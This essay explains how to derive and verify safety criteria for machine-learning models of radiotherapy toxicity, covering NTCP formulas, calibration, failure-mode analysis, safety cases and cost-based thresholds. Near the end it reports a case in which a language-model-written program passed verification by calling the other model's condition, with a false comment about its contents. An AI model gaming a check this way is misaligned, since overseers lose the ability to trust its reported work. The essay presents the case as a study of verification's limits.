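# Verifying safety criteria for machine-learning models of radiation risk

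## Radiation risk models and the cost of their errors

A radiation risk model estimates the probability that a given dose of radiation will cause a defined harm in a given patient. Hospitals already use simple models to plan radiotherapy, the treatment of cancer with ionising radiation, and researchers have been building more elaborate ones with machine learning for about twenty years. A wrong estimate can lead to a patient being injured or a tumour being undertreated. One way to address this risk is to specify in advance exactly what a model must never do, and then check that it meets these requirements. Each requirement, called a safety criterion, is a statement about the model's behaviour that is derived from a possible harm and can be checked as true or false. A mathematical proof can cover every patient in a stated range for some criteria, while others can only be tested on the records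 of real patients. Deciding which criteria are worth checking requires knowing how the models turn a dose into a risk and what happens when their estimates are wrong.

### Dose, volume and grade

Radiation kills tumour cells but also injures healthy cells in the beams' path. A higher dose controls more tumours and harms more patients. *A Patient-Specific Digital Twin for Adaptive Radiotherapy of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Sud, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as the central dilemma in treating locally advanced lung cancer, where the heart, oesophagus, spinal cord and healthy lung lie close to the target.

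Oncologists measure radiation dose in gray (Gy), or joules of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and usually give it in daily portions of about 2 Gy. Before treatment, planning software uses a CT scan to compute the dose to every small cube of the patient's body. This produces too many numbers to read, so planners summarize them for each organ in a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows, for each dose, what share of the organ receives at least that much. For the lung, two common summaries of the curve are V20, the percentage of the lung that receives 20 Gy or more, and the mean lung dose, which is the average dose over the healthy lung.

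The histogram discards the location of the dose, and location seems to matter. In *Radiation Dose Volume Effects in the Lung* (2010), Marks, Bentzen and colleagues found that breathlessness after radiotherapy was more common in patients with tumours in the lower lobes than in the upper ones. Their paper is the lung chapter of QUANTEC, a large review of the evidence on dose and injury in healthy organs.

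Toxicity is injury that the treatment causes to healthy tissue. *Advancing patient care* (Portocarrero-Bonifaz, Syed and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, which runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death). Acute toxicity appears during treatment or in the three months after it and mostly heals, but late toxicity, such as scarring, generally does not heal.

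The most common example in the literature is radiation pneumonitis, a lung inflammation that causes a dry cough, breathlessness and sometimes fever. Marks and colleagues estimate that roughly 5 to 50% of patients irradiated for lung cancer and 1 to 5% of those irradiated for breast cancer develop its symptomatic form. Most cases are moderate. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 680 lung-cancer patients from two centres and counted 203 cases of grade 2 or higher: 141 of grade 2, 49 of grade 3, 12 of grade 4, and one death, twelve days after the end of radiotherapy.

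Pneumonitis grades are less reliable than they look. Marks and colleagues point out that a course of steroids makes a case grade 3 on one older scale and grade 2 on several others, so a doctor who prescribes steroids readily will seem to have more patients with toxicity. In one prospective study that they cite, 28% of the patients with suspected pneumonitis also had another condition that complicated the diagnosis. Every model of pneumonitis, simple or complex, uses labels like these as ground truth.

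"Radiation risk" has other meanings that call for different models. It can mean the risk of cancer that the radiation causes years later. In the lung, this risk and the risk of pneumonitis depend on different parts of the dose. According to *Anatomy-dependent lung doses from 3D-conformal breast-cancer radiotherapy*, pneumonitis probably follows from the highly exposed parts of the lung, whereas low doses contribute more to later lung cancer than a linear relation would imply. Spreading the dose more thinly over more of the lung could therefore lower the risk of pneumonitis but raise the risk of cancer. The phrase can also refer to occupational exposure, the small doses that nuclear and hospital workers accumulate over a career and that their employers track with personal dosimeters. In *Artificial Intelligence and radiation protection*, Andresz, Zéphir and colleagues (2023) surveyed machine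 learning in radiation protection and found mostly theses and feasibility studies outside medical imaging. One example is a neural network that uses a worker's dosimeter to determine the day of a single high exposure, which is mainly a question about dose rather than harm.

Toxicity after radiotherapy is the better test case for safety criteria. Most published models concern it, and the clinical team knows the planned dose to each organ and can still change it. The injury also tends to appear within months (about 80% of pneumonitis cases appear within ten months), so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes while the predictions are still useful.

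### From a histogram to a probability

The classical models compute a normal tissue complication probability (NTCP), the chance that a dose distribution causes a given injury in a healthy organ. Bentzen, Constine and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Analyses of Normal Tissue Effects in the Clinic (QUANTEC)*, trace the best known of these models to tolerance doses that a task force under Emami published in 1991 for irradiating a third, two thirds or the whole of various organs. Good data were scarce, so the doses were largely a consensus of clinical opinion. Burman and colleagues fitted Lyman's curve, proposed a few years earlier, to these doses, and Kutcher and colleagues supplied a method for reducing an uneven dose to a simple equivalent. The resulting Lyman-Kutcher-Burman model was still the most widely used NTCP model in 2010, although nobody claimed that it described the biology in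 any depth.

It has two steps. The first replaces the histogram by a single number, the generalised equivalent uniform dose:

$$\text{gEUD} = \Big(\sum_i v_i D_i^{1/n}\Big)^n$$

Here $v_i$ is the fraction of the organ that receives dose $D_i$, and $n$ describes how the organ responds to partial irradiation. Suppose that 70% of a lung receives 5 Gy and 30% receives 55 Gy. With $n=1$ the formula gives the average dose, 3.5 + 16.5 = 20 Gy. With $n=0.1$ the high doses dominate, and the result is 48.8 Gy. A small $n$ suits organs that can fail when one small region receives a high dose, while an $n$ near 1 suits organs that can still function after losing a part. Marks and colleagues pooled the published values of $n$ for pneumonitis and got 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39), so for the lung, the first step amounts to taking the mean lung dose.

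The second step turns that dose into a probability:

$$\text{NTCP} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gEUD} - TD_{50}}{m \cdot TD_{50}}\right)$$

$TD_{50}$ is the dose at which half of the patients suffer the injury, $m$ sets how gradually the risk rises with dose, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If each patient has a personal tolerance dose, and these doses form a bell curve with mean $TD_{50}$ and standard deviation $m \cdot TD_{50}$, the NTCP is the share of patients whose tolerance the dose exceeds. The QUANTEC fit for pneumonitis has $TD_{50}$ = 31.4 Gy and $m$ = 0.45, so the standard deviation is about 14 Gy. Some of this wide spread must reflect differences between hospitals and grading scales as well as between patients' lungs.

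Marks and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve to the same data, and this is the version that later papers mostly quote:

$$\text{NTCP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{MLD})}}$$

MLD is the mean lung dose, $b_0 = -3.87$ (95% confidence interval −4.49 to −3.33) and $b_1 = 0.126$ per Gy (0.100 to 0.153). For the lung in the example above, with its mean of 20 Gy, the sum in the exponent is −3.87 + 0.126 × 20 = −1.35. Since $e^{1.35}$ is 3.86, the risk is 1/4.86, or 20.6%. Halving the mean dose to 10 Gy brings it down to 6.8%. The two fits agree closely:

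| Mean lung dose | Logistic fit | Lyman-Kutcher-Burman fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Gy | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 Gy | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| 20 Gy | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| 30 Gy | 47.8% | 46.1% |

The top row is nonsense, of course: nobody gets radiation pneumonitis without radiation. It is a useful reminder that a fitted curve keeps producing numbers well outside the range of the data behind it. Within that range the rise is gradual, and Marks and colleagues conclude that no mean lung dose is absolutely safe. Their advice is to keep it at or below 20 to 23 Gy if one wants a risk of no more than 20%. (Their own logistic fit gives 27% at 23 Gy, so the upper end of that advice is generous.)

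An earlier analysis of 540 pooled patients, *Radiation pneumonitis as a function of mean lung dose*, found nearly the same $TD_{50}$, 30.5 Gy, but a much smaller $m$ of 0.30, which would put the risk at 20 Gy at about 13% rather than 20.6%. That lower estimate does not account for differences between hospitals. Among lung-cancer patients, the incidence was about 13% at three of the centres and 3% at another, and the fit improved markedly when the researchers gave each centre its own offset of up to 11%.

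### What supervised learning adds

Supervised learning means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known outcomes of past patients. The logistic fit is a small example, with one input and two adjustable numbers. Machine-learning models take many inputs (age, lung disease, blood values, features of the CT scan, dozens of points on the histogram) and do not require anyone to specify the shape of the relation between them in advance. The logistic formula shows that the curve rises with dose at every point, because $b_1$ is positive. Ordinary training does not guarantee this for a more flexible model.

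The models discussed below are mainly decision trees and neural networks. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether the mean lung dose exceeds 15 Gy, that ends in a predicted risk. Single trees are crude, so practitioners generally use a tree ensemble, which adds or averages the outputs of many trees. Random forests and gradient boosting are the common types. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, transforms it, and passes on the result.

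Researchers evaluate all these models on a few measures. Sensitivity is the percentage of injured patients whom the model had flagged beforehand. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will be injured. Papers most often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the injury had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC does not measure calibration; dividing every predicted risk by three would leave it unchanged.

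Machine learning has improved the accuracy of risk predictions more clearly than the ranking of patients by risk. In *Machine learning for normal tissue complication probability prediction*, Samant, Ruysscher and colleagues (2023) compared machine-learning models with the Lyman-Kutcher-Burman model, using the same histograms of the salivary glands to predict dry mouth after head and neck radiotherapy. The machine-learning models had better accuracy and a better Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome), but a comparable AUC, which measures ranking.

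### How the predictions hold up on other patients

A flexible model can also overfit, which means it memorises its training patients. *Personalized diagnosis of radiation pneumonitis in breast cancer patients based on radiomics* (2025) reports eight models trained on image features from 116 patients. Three of them, all tree ensembles, clearly overfitted, with an AUC of 0.999 or 1 on those patients but 0.60, 0.69 and 0.73 on 29 test patients. Logistic regression did best on the test patients, at 0.93, though 29 patients are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

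It is easy to get good-looking results on a small test set. Portocarrero-Bonifaz and colleagues trained seven types of model to predict severe toxicity (grade 3 or higher) in women treated with internal radiotherapy for gynaecological cancers. The three best models were right for 80 to 85% of the 59 patients held out for testing. But only 14 of those patients had severe toxicity, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 76% of the time. The three models were right for two to five more patients than that. All 233 women in the study came from a single institution, so the result doesn't show how the models would do at another hospital.

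Predicting risk is harder for new patients than for those a model was built on, and the classical models have a poor record at it. Bentzen and colleagues describe a pneumonitis model that was built on 219 patients from one university hospital and performed badly on 129 patients from a multicentre trial. They also cite a comparison in which six published models, applied to the same 47 patients, predicted rates of severe pneumonitis from 4% to 21%.

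The most informative recent result comes from Chen and colleagues. They applied the QUANTEC formula, and a later model by Appelt and colleagues that adds age, smoking, lung disease, tumour position and the timing of chemotherapy, to 580 patients treated with modern techniques between 2018 and 2023. Both models substantially underestimated the risk. The mean lung dose in this group averaged 9.9 Gy, for which the QUANTEC formula gives a risk of about 7%, yet 178 of the 580 patients (31%) developed pneumonitis of grade 2 or higher. Chen and colleagues then built a new model on these patients and tested it, unchanged, on 100 patients from a different centre. It ranked them about as well as it had ranked the original patients, with an AUC of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.83). However, its absolute risks were too high, with predicted odds of pneumonitis nearly three times what they should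 have been. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.207. Predicting a 25% risk for every patient, which was the actual rate in the group, would have scored 0.188. This comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, since nobody knows the rate in advance, but it shows that poor calibration can cancel out the value of decent ranking.

Models in this field seem to reach an AUC in the low 0.70s. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) report a mean AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for deep neural networks that predict toxicity and tumour control in head and neck cancer, with an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. In *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026) do not consider validated toxicity models firmly established in gynaecological cancer.

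*Machine Learning-Based Models for Prediction of Toxicity Outcomes in Radiotherapy* (Isaksson, Pepa and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 53 studies and found that clinical adoption lagged well behind research, which it attributed partly to how hard the models are to interpret. Clinics routinely use older methods, mainly fixed limits on the dose-volume histogram but also Lyman-Kutcher-Burman models in the planning software. According to *Advances in Radiation Therapy for Unresectable Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2026 review, current guidelines recommend keeping V20 below 30% where possible. The review traces that limit to a study in which pneumonitis of grade 2 or higher developed in 8.7% of patients with a V20 under 20%, compared with 85% of those above 31%. Sud and colleagues also describe current practice as based on population-wide NTCP models and dose-volume limits. Bentzen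 and colleagues warned that routine use of even these methods does not prove that patients are better off, and that only randomised trials could settle the question.

### Missed injuries and false alarms

A model can underestimate or overestimate a patient's risk, and either error can do harm. If it underestimates the risk, the team goes ahead with a plan it would otherwise have changed. The result is usually an illness that steroids can treat, but it is sometimes fatal. *Acute and Late Toxicities of Concurrent Chemoradiotherapy*, a 2017 review, gives a rate of about 2% for fatal pneumonitis in locally advanced lung cancer, and a lower rate with modern planning.

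The averages hide much higher risks in some groups of patients. Marks and colleagues cite series of patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, in which between 8 and 46% died of pneumonitis after surgery and a then new form of radiotherapy. For patients who have had a lung removed for this disease, the same paper advises a mean dose below 8 Gy to the remaining lung. The paper's logistic formula gives a risk of 5% at 8 Gy, which is consistent with this advice because the formula summarises patients who mostly had two lungs and were treated with an older technique. However, nothing in the formula prevents a user from applying it to a patient with one lung.

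Overestimating risk can also harm radiotherapy patients, so it is a mistake to build overestimates into a model deliberately for safety. Marks and colleagues note that the risk of pneumonitis limits the dose that some patients receive and may therefore hamper control of the tumour. Bentzen and colleagues list lung cancer trials in which an NTCP estimate determined each patient's dose. In such a scheme, an inflated estimate reduces the dose to the tumour, and a tumour that survives treatment can be fatal, as pneumonitis can. Isaksson and colleagues state the clinical rule that, when the aim is cure, sparing healthy organs should not compromise coverage of the target.

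Tumour recurrences caused by an overly pessimistic model are harder to count than cases of pneumonitis, so there is much less evidence on the size of this harm than on toxicity. A higher dose does not always help, either. In RTOG 0617, a trial of dose escalation in lung cancer, the higher dose brought no benefit. *Application of Radiomics for the Prediction of Radiation-Induced Toxicity* cites a secondary analysis suggesting that extra deaths from heart and lung damage may have been the reason. Pneumonitis also sometimes prevents patients from completing treatment or starting the planned follow-on drug therapy, so failing to predict it may reduce tumour control as well.

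A false alarm is different from an error in a patient's estimated risk. Bentzen and colleagues imagine a model that reliably separates patients with a 10% risk from patients with a 40% risk. They think it would very likely be useful, even though 60% of the people in its high-risk group would never develop the injury. Sensitivity and specificity count those people as false alarms, but the model estimated their risk correctly. A dangerous overestimate would be giving a 40% risk to a patient whose real risk is 20%.

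If the average error of Chen and colleagues' new model at the second centre applied to every patient there, someone with a true risk of 20% would have received a prediction of just over 40%. The consequences depend on the action threshold, which is the predicted risk at or above which the clinical team changes the treatment or monitoring, and on which change the team makes. Chen and colleagues mention both closer surveillance after treatment and stricter limits on lung dose. A few extra scans are a small burden for a patient who stays well. Lowering the prediction to 20% through dose alone would mean cutting the mean lung dose by about 8 Gy, based on the slope of the QUANTEC curve, and patients at that centre averaged less than 10 Gy to begin with.

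## From clinical harm to a checkable safety criterion

Suppose that a clinic reviews the radiotherapy plan of every lung-cancer patient whose predicted risk of pneumonitis is 20% or more. The error it has most reason to fear is a low score for a patient at high risk, because then nobody looks at the plan again. One exact statement directed at that error is:

$$\text{for every patient } x \text{ in } X:\quad \text{MLD}(x) \ge 20 \text{ Gy} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge 0.20$$

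Here $f(x)$ is the predicted risk for patient $x$, MLD is the mean lung dose, and $X$ is the set of patients the statement covers, for example adults with two lungs and a mean lung dose of up to 35 Gy. The 20 Gy figure comes from the QUANTEC curve, which gives a risk of 20.6% at that dose. If a patient's lung dose alone implies a risk of about one in five, the predicted risk must never be below the level at which the clinic acts.

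This is a safety criterion, and the range $X$ is part of it because a model could satisfy the inequality for patients with two lungs but violate it for patients with one. According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), formal verification certifies that a system has a specified property in a specified environment.

### Accuracy targets, guidelines and explanations

An accuracy target, such as an AUC of at least 0.80, is just as exact, but it describes an average. A model can reach 0.80 and still assign a risk of 3% to a few heavily irradiated patients. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) calls for a move from average accuracy to proof that a model respects specific constraints. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, trace the problem to training, which minimises an average loss. That loss usually measures the distance between prediction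 and outcome, which is a poor measure of human harm. For example, a road-sign reader makes one error whether it reads a 40 mph limit as 70 or as 30, but only reading it as 70 is likely to kill someone.

A performance figure can be a safety criterion if it is derived from an analysis of harm. For example, "sensitivity of at least 90% for severe pneumonitis" qualifies if the 90% comes from an analysis of what happens to the patients the model misses, but not if it is simply what the best model achieved.

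Clinical guidelines are written for the people who treat the patient. "Keep V20 below 30% where possible" constrains the treatment plan, so a risk model's output can neither comply with it nor violate it. The words "where possible" also leave room for judgement, which a criterion cannot do. Guidelines are still useful for developing criteria because they record which doses worry clinicians.

An explanation, such as a list of the features that contributed most to a patient's score, does not give a criterion that a model can pass or fail. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers came to propose explanations as a remedy for the lack of a clear specification to check medical models against. An explanation can help a physicist notice that a model relies on something absurd. But Varshney and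 Alemzadeh point out that an interpretation added after training is not the rule the model uses, so a reassuring interpretation is little evidence that the model is safe.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a component meets its specification, and validation checks that it is fit for its purpose, in the usage of the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). (The second word is a nuisance. Machine-learning engineers often call the data on which they tune a model a "validation set", and clinical researchers call a test on new patients "external validation".)

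The QUANTEC formula meets the criterion above. It gives a risk of 20.6% at 20 Gy, and because its dose coefficient is positive, it gives a higher risk at every higher dose. This proof is an example of verification, and patient data could not refute it, because it concerns only the formula.

Validation requires patient data. At the first of the two centres that Chen and colleagues studied, nearly a third of the 580 patients developed pneumonitis, although their average lung dose was only half of the 19.7 Gy at which the formula reaches 0.20. The clinic would not change the plan for a patient with that average dose. So although the formula satisfies the criterion for every possible patient, it would still miss most of the injuries in a modern clinic. Both need repair because the formula underestimates the risk and the criterion places no constraint on the doses that most of these patients receive.

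### Where the hazards come from

Radiotherapy departments already have a method for listing what can go wrong, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team maps a process step by step and writes down the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

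For a risk model, the list might include a wrongly drawn lung outline that distorts the mean lung dose, a missing blood value that the software replaces with a default, and a score from an older version of the plan. It would also include the hazard from the start of this section, a high-risk patient scored as low risk. This last hazard would probably get a high score for difficulty of detection, since nothing looks wrong on the day of planning and symptoms take weeks or months to appear.

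The published analyses concern other parts of radiotherapy, but they give a fair idea of what the method finds. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system that outlines organs and plans treatments automatically. Experts had already analysed it twice, and the second analysis had produced 290 failure modes. The team of physicists, engineers and software developers then used four language models to generate 190 more candidates. They discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that neither earlier analysis had listed.

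Three of the 79 failures scored above 125, the level an earlier study had used to mark high risk. The worst, with a score of 360, was staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. The other two also came from confusion about who was responsible for what. Two user groups in South Africa found these failures plausible but thought their own safeguards made them unlikely.

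The language models were much less useful for ranking hazards than for suggesting them. They gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts. The models rated the failures far more severe than the experts did (7.3 against 4.1) and harder to detect (5.4 against 2.8). A team that relied on the models' scores would have put a lot of effort into minor problems.

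Even the experts' scores need careful interpretation, because very different failures can get the same number. Scores of 10, 2 and 3 multiply to 60, as do scores of 3, 4 and 5, although the first failure could be a rare death and the second a fairly common nuisance. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) describes its scores for proton therapy as semi-quantitative and warns against reading them as calibrated probabilities. It also traces 33 of 44 failure modes (75%) to people, procedures, communication or the interaction between staff and systems. If the share is similar for risk models, most of the hazards on the list will never become criteria for the model, because no property of its output would prevent them.

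### From hazard to safety case

The best-developed method for turning the remaining hazards into criteria is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set it out in six stages. Its final product is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the lung example, with illustrative figures, the chain could look like this:

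| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient at high risk of pneumonitis gets a low score, and the team keeps a plan it would have changed |
| System safety requirement | Every high-risk patient's plan shall go to review before treatment starts |
| Requirement on the model | The model shall give high-risk patients a score that triggers the review |
| Exact criteria | $f(x) \ge 0.20$ whenever the mean lung dose is 20 Gy or more; sensitivity of at least 90% for severe pneumonitis |
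| Evidence | A proof of the first criterion; for the second, results on patients whose data the developers never saw |
| Claim in the safety case | For the stated range of patients, the model meets the safety requirement that the planning process places on it |

The first stage, scoping, determines how much of the system's safety depends on the model. If a physician independently assesses every patient's lung risk, the system can tolerate more misses by the model than if the model's score alone triggers the review. Hawkins and colleagues add that the analysis must allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine, which weakens this kind of safeguard.

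In the second stage, the team translates the requirement into something it can measure on the model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing. The box its vision model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. AMLAS always requires criteria for both performance and robustness (how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data). Domain experts then review the criteria, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

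The third stage requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney failure whose training data came from a population that was 93.6% male. On accuracy, they cite a study of eye images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. This is a concern for pneumonitis grades, which depend partly on how readily a doctor prescribes steroids.

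In the fourth stage, the developers train the model and test it internally. In the fifth, a team with its own data verifies the model, using at least one test or formal proof for each criterion. The sixth covers installing the model in the hospital's systems and testing it further there. The stages form a loop, so if a check fails in the fifth, the team can go back to retrain the model or rewrite the criterion.

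The second stage is the hardest. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they write for it. The gap widens when software takes over a judgement that an accountable professional used to make, because the professional never had to spell it out. In the table, "high-risk patient" became "mean lung dose of 20 Gy or more". An oncologist would object that a patient with one lung is at high risk well below 20 Gy. A criterion restricted to patients with two lungs does not protect that patient.

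Clinical harm has to be translated into an explicit criterion because training data cannot fully define what the model should do. The National Academies observe that a learned component's training examples are in effect its specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete. It is weakest for rare events. Only one of the 680 patients at Chen and colleagues' two centres died of pneumonitis, and no model can learn from one death which patients are likely to die.

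### What manufacturers do

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) discussed AMLAS with two healthcare manufacturers in a series of online workshops, described in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. Manufacturer A's model acts as a second reader of mammograms. Manufacturer B's model identifies patients likely to need unplanned hospital care, and the manufacturer's staff then coach them.

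Both companies accepted the idea of starting from the safety of the whole system, but neither did so explicitly, and both inferred safety from performance. Manufacturer A found that "it is difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety". Manufacturer B wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death. The requirement about missed cases is close to a real safety criterion because it names the harm. Laher and colleagues warn that general performance figures can compromise safety if they are not specific enough, for instance when different types of patient need different figures.

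Both manufacturers verified their models only by testing, although AMLAS also allows formal proof. Manufacturer B expected engineers to see safety work as an extra task that distracts from their main one. It also thought that separate verification data might be hard to obtain. The manufacturers' main complaints about AMLAS were that it involves a lot of manual record-keeping and needs more guidance on where clinicians should be involved. Laher and colleagues found that it also has too little guidance on monitoring after installation.

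The reviewers conclude that AMLAS suits healthcare if it comes with supplementary guidance. The review covers only two companies, and its favourable verdict is not independent because one reviewer, Ibrahim Habli, is also an author of AMLAS. The finding that neither company derived its targets from hazards is more convincing, because the reviewers had no obvious reason to want it.

Consulting clinicians does not automatically produce criteria either, so they have to be asked specifically which outputs would be dangerous for which patients. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews and simulations with the people who will use a system, using an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care as an example. The resulting requirements include preserving the staff's clinical skills, providing a manual override and avoiding too many alerts. These are sensible,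 but they concern training and the design of the controls.

### Deriving the action threshold

The 0.20 in the example is a value judgement in numerical form. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a miss, which means leaving the plan alone for a patient who then suffers the injury. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, which means changing the plan of a patient who would have stayed well. Each is the extra cost compared with the right decision for that patient. If the patient's risk is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good when

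$$p\,C_{FN} \ge (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to put an absolute value on the harm of pneumonitis. A ratio of nine to one gives 0.10, and equal harms give 0.50.

It is easy to put the wrong values into the formula, because the right threshold depends on how well the intervention works, which the model cannot predict. Suppose the injury does 5 units of harm and changing the plan does 1. If the change always prevents the injury, a miss does 5 − 1 = 4 units more harm than the right decision, and the threshold is 0.20. If the change prevents only half of the injuries, it prevents on average 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 units of net harm for a patient who would otherwise have been injured, and the threshold rises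 to 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40. The threshold also differs between interventions. A few extra scans after treatment justify a lower threshold than a dose reduction that might let the tumour survive.

The threshold also works as intended only if the predicted risks are calibrated. At the second centre in Chen and colleagues' study, their new model's predicted odds were nearly three times too high. A clinic there that acted at a predicted risk of 0.20 would, on average, be acting at a true risk of about 0.08, and so would unintentionally be treating a miss as about twelve times as bad as a false alarm.

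### Who sets the costs

Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a loss function depends on whose perspective it represents, and that what people accept as safe varies widely between fields. For example, society tolerates far more deaths on the road than in commercial aviation. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for risk acceptance criteria: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of stakeholders such as domain experts and users. In ordinary practice, a clinician interprets a vague idea of tolerable risk for each patient. Hawkins and colleagues expect that, with machine learning, developers and domain experts will have to interpret it at the design stage.

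Patients want different trade-offs. A woman who already struggles for breath may consider a missed pneumonitis nine times as bad as an unnecessary plan change, which gives her a threshold of 0.10. A man whose main fear is that the tumour will return may consider it only twice as bad, which gives him a threshold of 0.33. With a fixed threshold of 0.20, the clinic would leave her plan alone at a predicted risk of 15% and change his at 30%, against both patients' preferences.

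One solution is for the model to report the probability and for the doctor and patient to choose the threshold together. A criterion built around 0.20 would then not be enough, because the woman needs protection against a score that falls wrongly below 0.10. The clinic would need a similar inequality for each threshold in use. On the QUANTEC curve, scores would have to be at least 0.10 at mean lung doses of 13.3 Gy or more, at least 0.20 at 19.7 Gy or more, and at least 0.33 at about 25 Gy or more. The system's overall sensitivity would also be harder to state in advance if the doctor changed the threshold from patient to patient.

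### How much risk is acceptable

No threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms, so a safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In Britain, regulators require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): those responsible must keep reducing it until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose to apply this principle to models. They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's outputs, including correct ones, whose benefits count as negative harm:

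$$R_m = \sum_s \sum_o \Pr(s)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,I(s,o)$$

Here $s$ is the true situation, $o$ is the model's output, and $I(s,o)$ is the impact when that output occurs in that situation. A model whose outputs nobody uses has no model risk. A model's risk should be compared with the risks of the alternatives. For a radiation risk model, the alternative would usually be a fixed dose limit.

Their worked example concerns X-ray images of welds. They compare a human inspector (whom they assume to be perfect), an automatic classifier, and a hybrid in which the inspector sees only the welds the classifier flags for serious damage. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, at about £44 per image compared with £350 for the inspector. It is the most expensive for cracked welds, at about £3,441 compared with £1,350, because the inspector never sees the cracks the classifier misses. A clinic where doctors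 review only the patients the model flags would have the same problem, because the doctors could correct false alarms but not misses.

Di Francesco and colleagues also offer a rule for when to stop testing. They estimate how much better decisions would be if all uncertainty about the model's reliability disappeared, which gives an upper limit on the value of further verification. This limit was £5,107 for 100 images of one type of defect. It was zero for sound welds, even though the classifier had misread 5 of 77 of them, because no test result was likely to change the best strategy.

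This is a good way to direct effort towards tests that could change a decision, but it is a weak rule for deciding when to stop testing in medicine. Di Francesco and colleagues stop when verification costs more than it is expected to save. Their definition of ALARP is more demanding, because a cost can exceed a benefit without being disproportionate to it. The calculation also adds up all harms in pounds without considering whether they are fairly distributed, so a clinic could lower its total by accepting more injuries in a small group of patients.

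### When the criterion itself is wrong

A sceptic can object that none of this helps if the list of criteria is incomplete or the criteria misstate what the clinicians meant, and the evidence supports both concerns. A third expert analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant found 79 failure modes that the first two had missed, and there is no reason to think it found them all.

The second problem is harder to see because a proof can succeed despite it. Maji (2026) studied it in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using 96 documents that list clinical trial eligibility rules, such as limits on age or blood values. One language model read the rules literally and wrote them as a formal condition. A second model read the same text for its clinical intent and wrote a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. A verifier then checked whether the program and the condition gave the same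 answer for every possible patient.

When the same language model filled both roles, the two versions matched in 59.3% of the 91 documents that Maji could evaluate. In 26.4% they contradicted each other, and in the rest one version included rules that the other had missed. Agreement fell from 78.6% for documents with one to three numerical limits to 15.4% for those with eight or more. A pair of newer models did worse, with 34.4% agreement and more contradictions. The versions typically differed on whether a limit was inclusive ("over 20 Gy" or "20 Gy or more"), whether an exclusion rule had been reversed correctly, and which units applied.

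These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because Maji told one model to read the rules literally and the other to interpret them, which made disagreement more likely. Maji also had no human reading of the rules to compare with, so nobody knows which version was right when the two differed.

Maji also found two ways for verification to succeed without real agreement. In a preliminary version of the experiment, both models worked from the same ready-made list of extracted facts, so they had no opportunity to disagree, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. In the main experiment, one program passed because it called the other model's condition instead of working out its own. The verifier correctly accepted it because the two answers could never differ, even though a comment in the program stated that the text contained no numerical limits. Maji found only one such case,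 so it is unclear how often this happens.

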